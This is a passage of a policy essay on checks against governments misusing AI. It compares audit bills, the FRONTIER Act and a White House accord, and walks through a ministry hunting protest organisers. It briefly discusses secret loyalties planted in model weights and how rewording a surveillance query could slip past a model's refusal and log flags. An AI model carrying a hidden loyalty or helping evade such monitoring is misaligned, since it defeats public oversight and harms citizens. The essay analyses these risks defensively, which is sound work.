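| "All lawful uses" clause | Legislators, but the executive interprets the law | The agency | The agency | Courts, if a case reaches them |
| O'Keefe's approval rule | Congress, for each system | Congress, through required reports | Congress, by ending the approval, or a court | Prosecutors and courts |
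| Forethought's logs and flags | Congress | The court or committee that receives the flags | A court, if Congress gives it the power | Not specified |
| Independent body for AI | The body and the companies that join | The body, as far as companies give it access | The body, through the developer | Public criticism and investors |

### Audit laws and the White House Accord

Legislators have so far worked more on auditing companies than on overseeing agencies. Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have independent audits. California legislators introduced two related bills in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify developers that volunteered, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits, an incentive similar to the one in Ball's proposal. AB 1405 would have required the state to enrol AI auditors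 and take complaints about their misconduct. It could improve audits that other laws require, but it doesn't require any company to have one.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or specify a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the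 message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The accord quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. A company could add political misuse, but the quoted passages don't require it. Auditors are to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", which gives little protection if a chief executive intends the misuse. The board committee might protect against this if the chief executive doesn't control the board. The text also suggests that turning these steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

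The FRONTIER Act would require outside checks on some AI developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

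The bill splits the four jobs fairly well when the suspect is a company. A developer could challenge a suspension in court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. State attorneys general could receive reports and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so punishment wouldn't depend entirely on officials who serve the president. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for clearer auditing provisions in a statement on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justify releasing it.

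But the bill offers very little protection when the government is the suspect. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the June draft's threshold of casualties and financial damage for catastrophic risks, and it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". One clause partly addresses the danger of secret loyalty by requiring developers to report unauthorised modification of a model's weights. A developer that found a loyalty planted by a foreign agent would have to tell the government, but a chief executive who had ordered the change could argue that it was authorised.

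Trahan released an outline of her revised bill on 19 November. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July version would have displaced Illinois's audit duty, but the revision spares stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). None of the changes Lau and colleagues describe extends the bill to government surveillance.

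A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer. It would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill also counts a significant erosion of civil liberties as a reportable AI risk, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. But tests before release would miss most political misuse, and the Department of Energy is part of the executive branch.

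| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach political misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | State law; audits compulsory for the developers it covers | Probably not, if it defines harm as the federal drafts do |
| California SB 813 (as introduced) | Bill; certification optional | Barely; its incentive is protection from lawsuits, which victims of surveillance can seldom bring |
| California AB 1405 (as introduced) | Bill; rules for auditors only | Only if another law orders an audit of such use |
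| White House Accord | Voluntary | Its quoted terms don't mention it |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Federal bill | Excludes lawful federal activity; covers unauthorised changes to a model |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Outline of a bill | No reported change adds it |
| Senate bill S. 2938 | Federal bill | Covers erosion of civil liberties, but focuses on developers |

Audits are more likely than limits on the executive to become federal law. Representative Sam Liccardo said in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Even so, two of the three speakers at a panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

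### A ministry looks for protest organisers

Suppose the interior ministry of a democracy buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker. It wants a system that identifies the organisers of a series of anti-government marches by looking for phones that repeatedly arrive early and gather at the same addresses beforehand. Organising a march is legal, and in this country so is buying the data.

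A warrant rule like Montana's would stop the plan at the purchase, before any AI was involved. Without such a rule, the supplier could still refuse, and a law against retaliation would let it do so safely, but the ministry could try its competitors. An independent body could order its member companies to withdraw if it learned of the contract, perhaps from an employee.

O'Keefe's rule would require the ministry to tell legislators what the system was for before switching it on. An honest answer would alarm the opposition and probably some of the government's own members, but a vague one such as "crowd safety" might get through. Legislators could guard against that by approving the system only on condition that it not be used to track lawful protest. If they had exempted narrow AI, the ministry might not have to ask them at all, since matching phones to places and dates is a narrow task.

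If the system went into use, Forethought's log would record the first search. The ministry would already have its list of names, but a court with power to suspend the system could act before the police visited anyone. A model trained on published rules might refuse the search, but it might not if the ministry left out any mention of protests and asked only for phones that had reached certain squares by noon on certain dates. Even if nobody noticed the flag, an analyst who understood the search's purpose could take the evidence to a legislative committee, if the law allowed it.

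The audit laws and the White House Accord would not stop the ministry at any step, because their auditors look at how a developer manages catastrophic risks, and a list of protest organisers does not count as a catastrophic risk.

In an autocracy, the ministry could go through all the same procedures without resistance. The legislature would approve the system and the courts would uphold it. The logs could make matters worse, because the ruler's officers could use them to find analysts who searched half-heartedly. Only outsiders could interfere. A foreign developer that hosts its model could refuse to serve the ministry or cut off its access, the developer's government could forbid the sale, and an independent body could order its members to withdraw. None of them could stop the ministry if it used its own software or ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

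Yoon's attempt in South Korea shows what these arrangements might do in a democracy whose leader turns against it. A president who has decided to break the constitution won't wait for a vote on a surveillance system. But a default ban would leave him with fewer systems already installed, and officials ordered to activate a system would know that the order was illegal, as Lieutenant Colonel Ryu knew when she read her own order.

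### Secrecy, cost, dependence and speed

Intelligence agencies will object that they can't explain their systems to hundreds of legislators. The usual answer is to brief a few, which worked badly for StellarWind. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members who knew about the programme, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he couldn't properly evaluate it because secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers. O'Keefe's research office would give such members experts with security clearances. Congress could also publish the limits on an agency while keeping its methods secret. For example, the public could know that the agency is barred from using AI to track lawful protest, but not how it finds spies.

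The cost of reviewing the logs depends on their scope. Suppose, with invented figures, that a department's staff send AI systems a million requests a day, of which ten are abusive. Flagging software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, so reviewers get about 1,000 false alarms along with 9 real ones. At 15 minutes each, that is about 250 hours of work a day, enough for more than 30 people. If all the abuse occurs among the 50,000 requests that concern domestic investigations, and reviewers read only the flags from those requests, they get about 50 false alarms, and two people can do the work. This is a good reason to combine Forethought's logs with a short list of protected functions like O'Keefe's.

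Auditors may depend on the organisations they audit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, told the panel on 1 December that lawmakers there were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. Verifiers would need a licence, which the Commerce Department would have to revoke if they lost their independence from the AI industry. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than any statute could. But verifiers might also compete by being lenient, so the plan depends on a regulator willing to revoke licences.

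That regulator is part of the executive. The bill tests a verifier's independence from the industry in several ways but doesn't test its independence from the government, and a verifier might fear losing its licence if its findings embarrassed the president. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the June draft would also have made verifiers immune from claims for losses caused by models they had audited. That would have given them less reason to be careful. An industry-wide fund like the one proposed for the Oversight Board's successor could help if someone other than the developer assigned the auditors.

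The remaining objection is that oversight delays a democracy while its rivals go ahead. Forethought takes this seriously, because a democracy's safeguards matter only if it survives foreign competition, and it prefers measures that barely slow adoption. Delay is most dangerous in weapons and foreign intelligence. It does much less harm in the functions on O'Keefe's list. For example, making an interior ministry wait six months for permission to analyse citizens' movements gives no foreign army an advantage. Catching foreign spies at home is an exception, and Congress could approve systems for that purpose in advance and ban their use for anything else.
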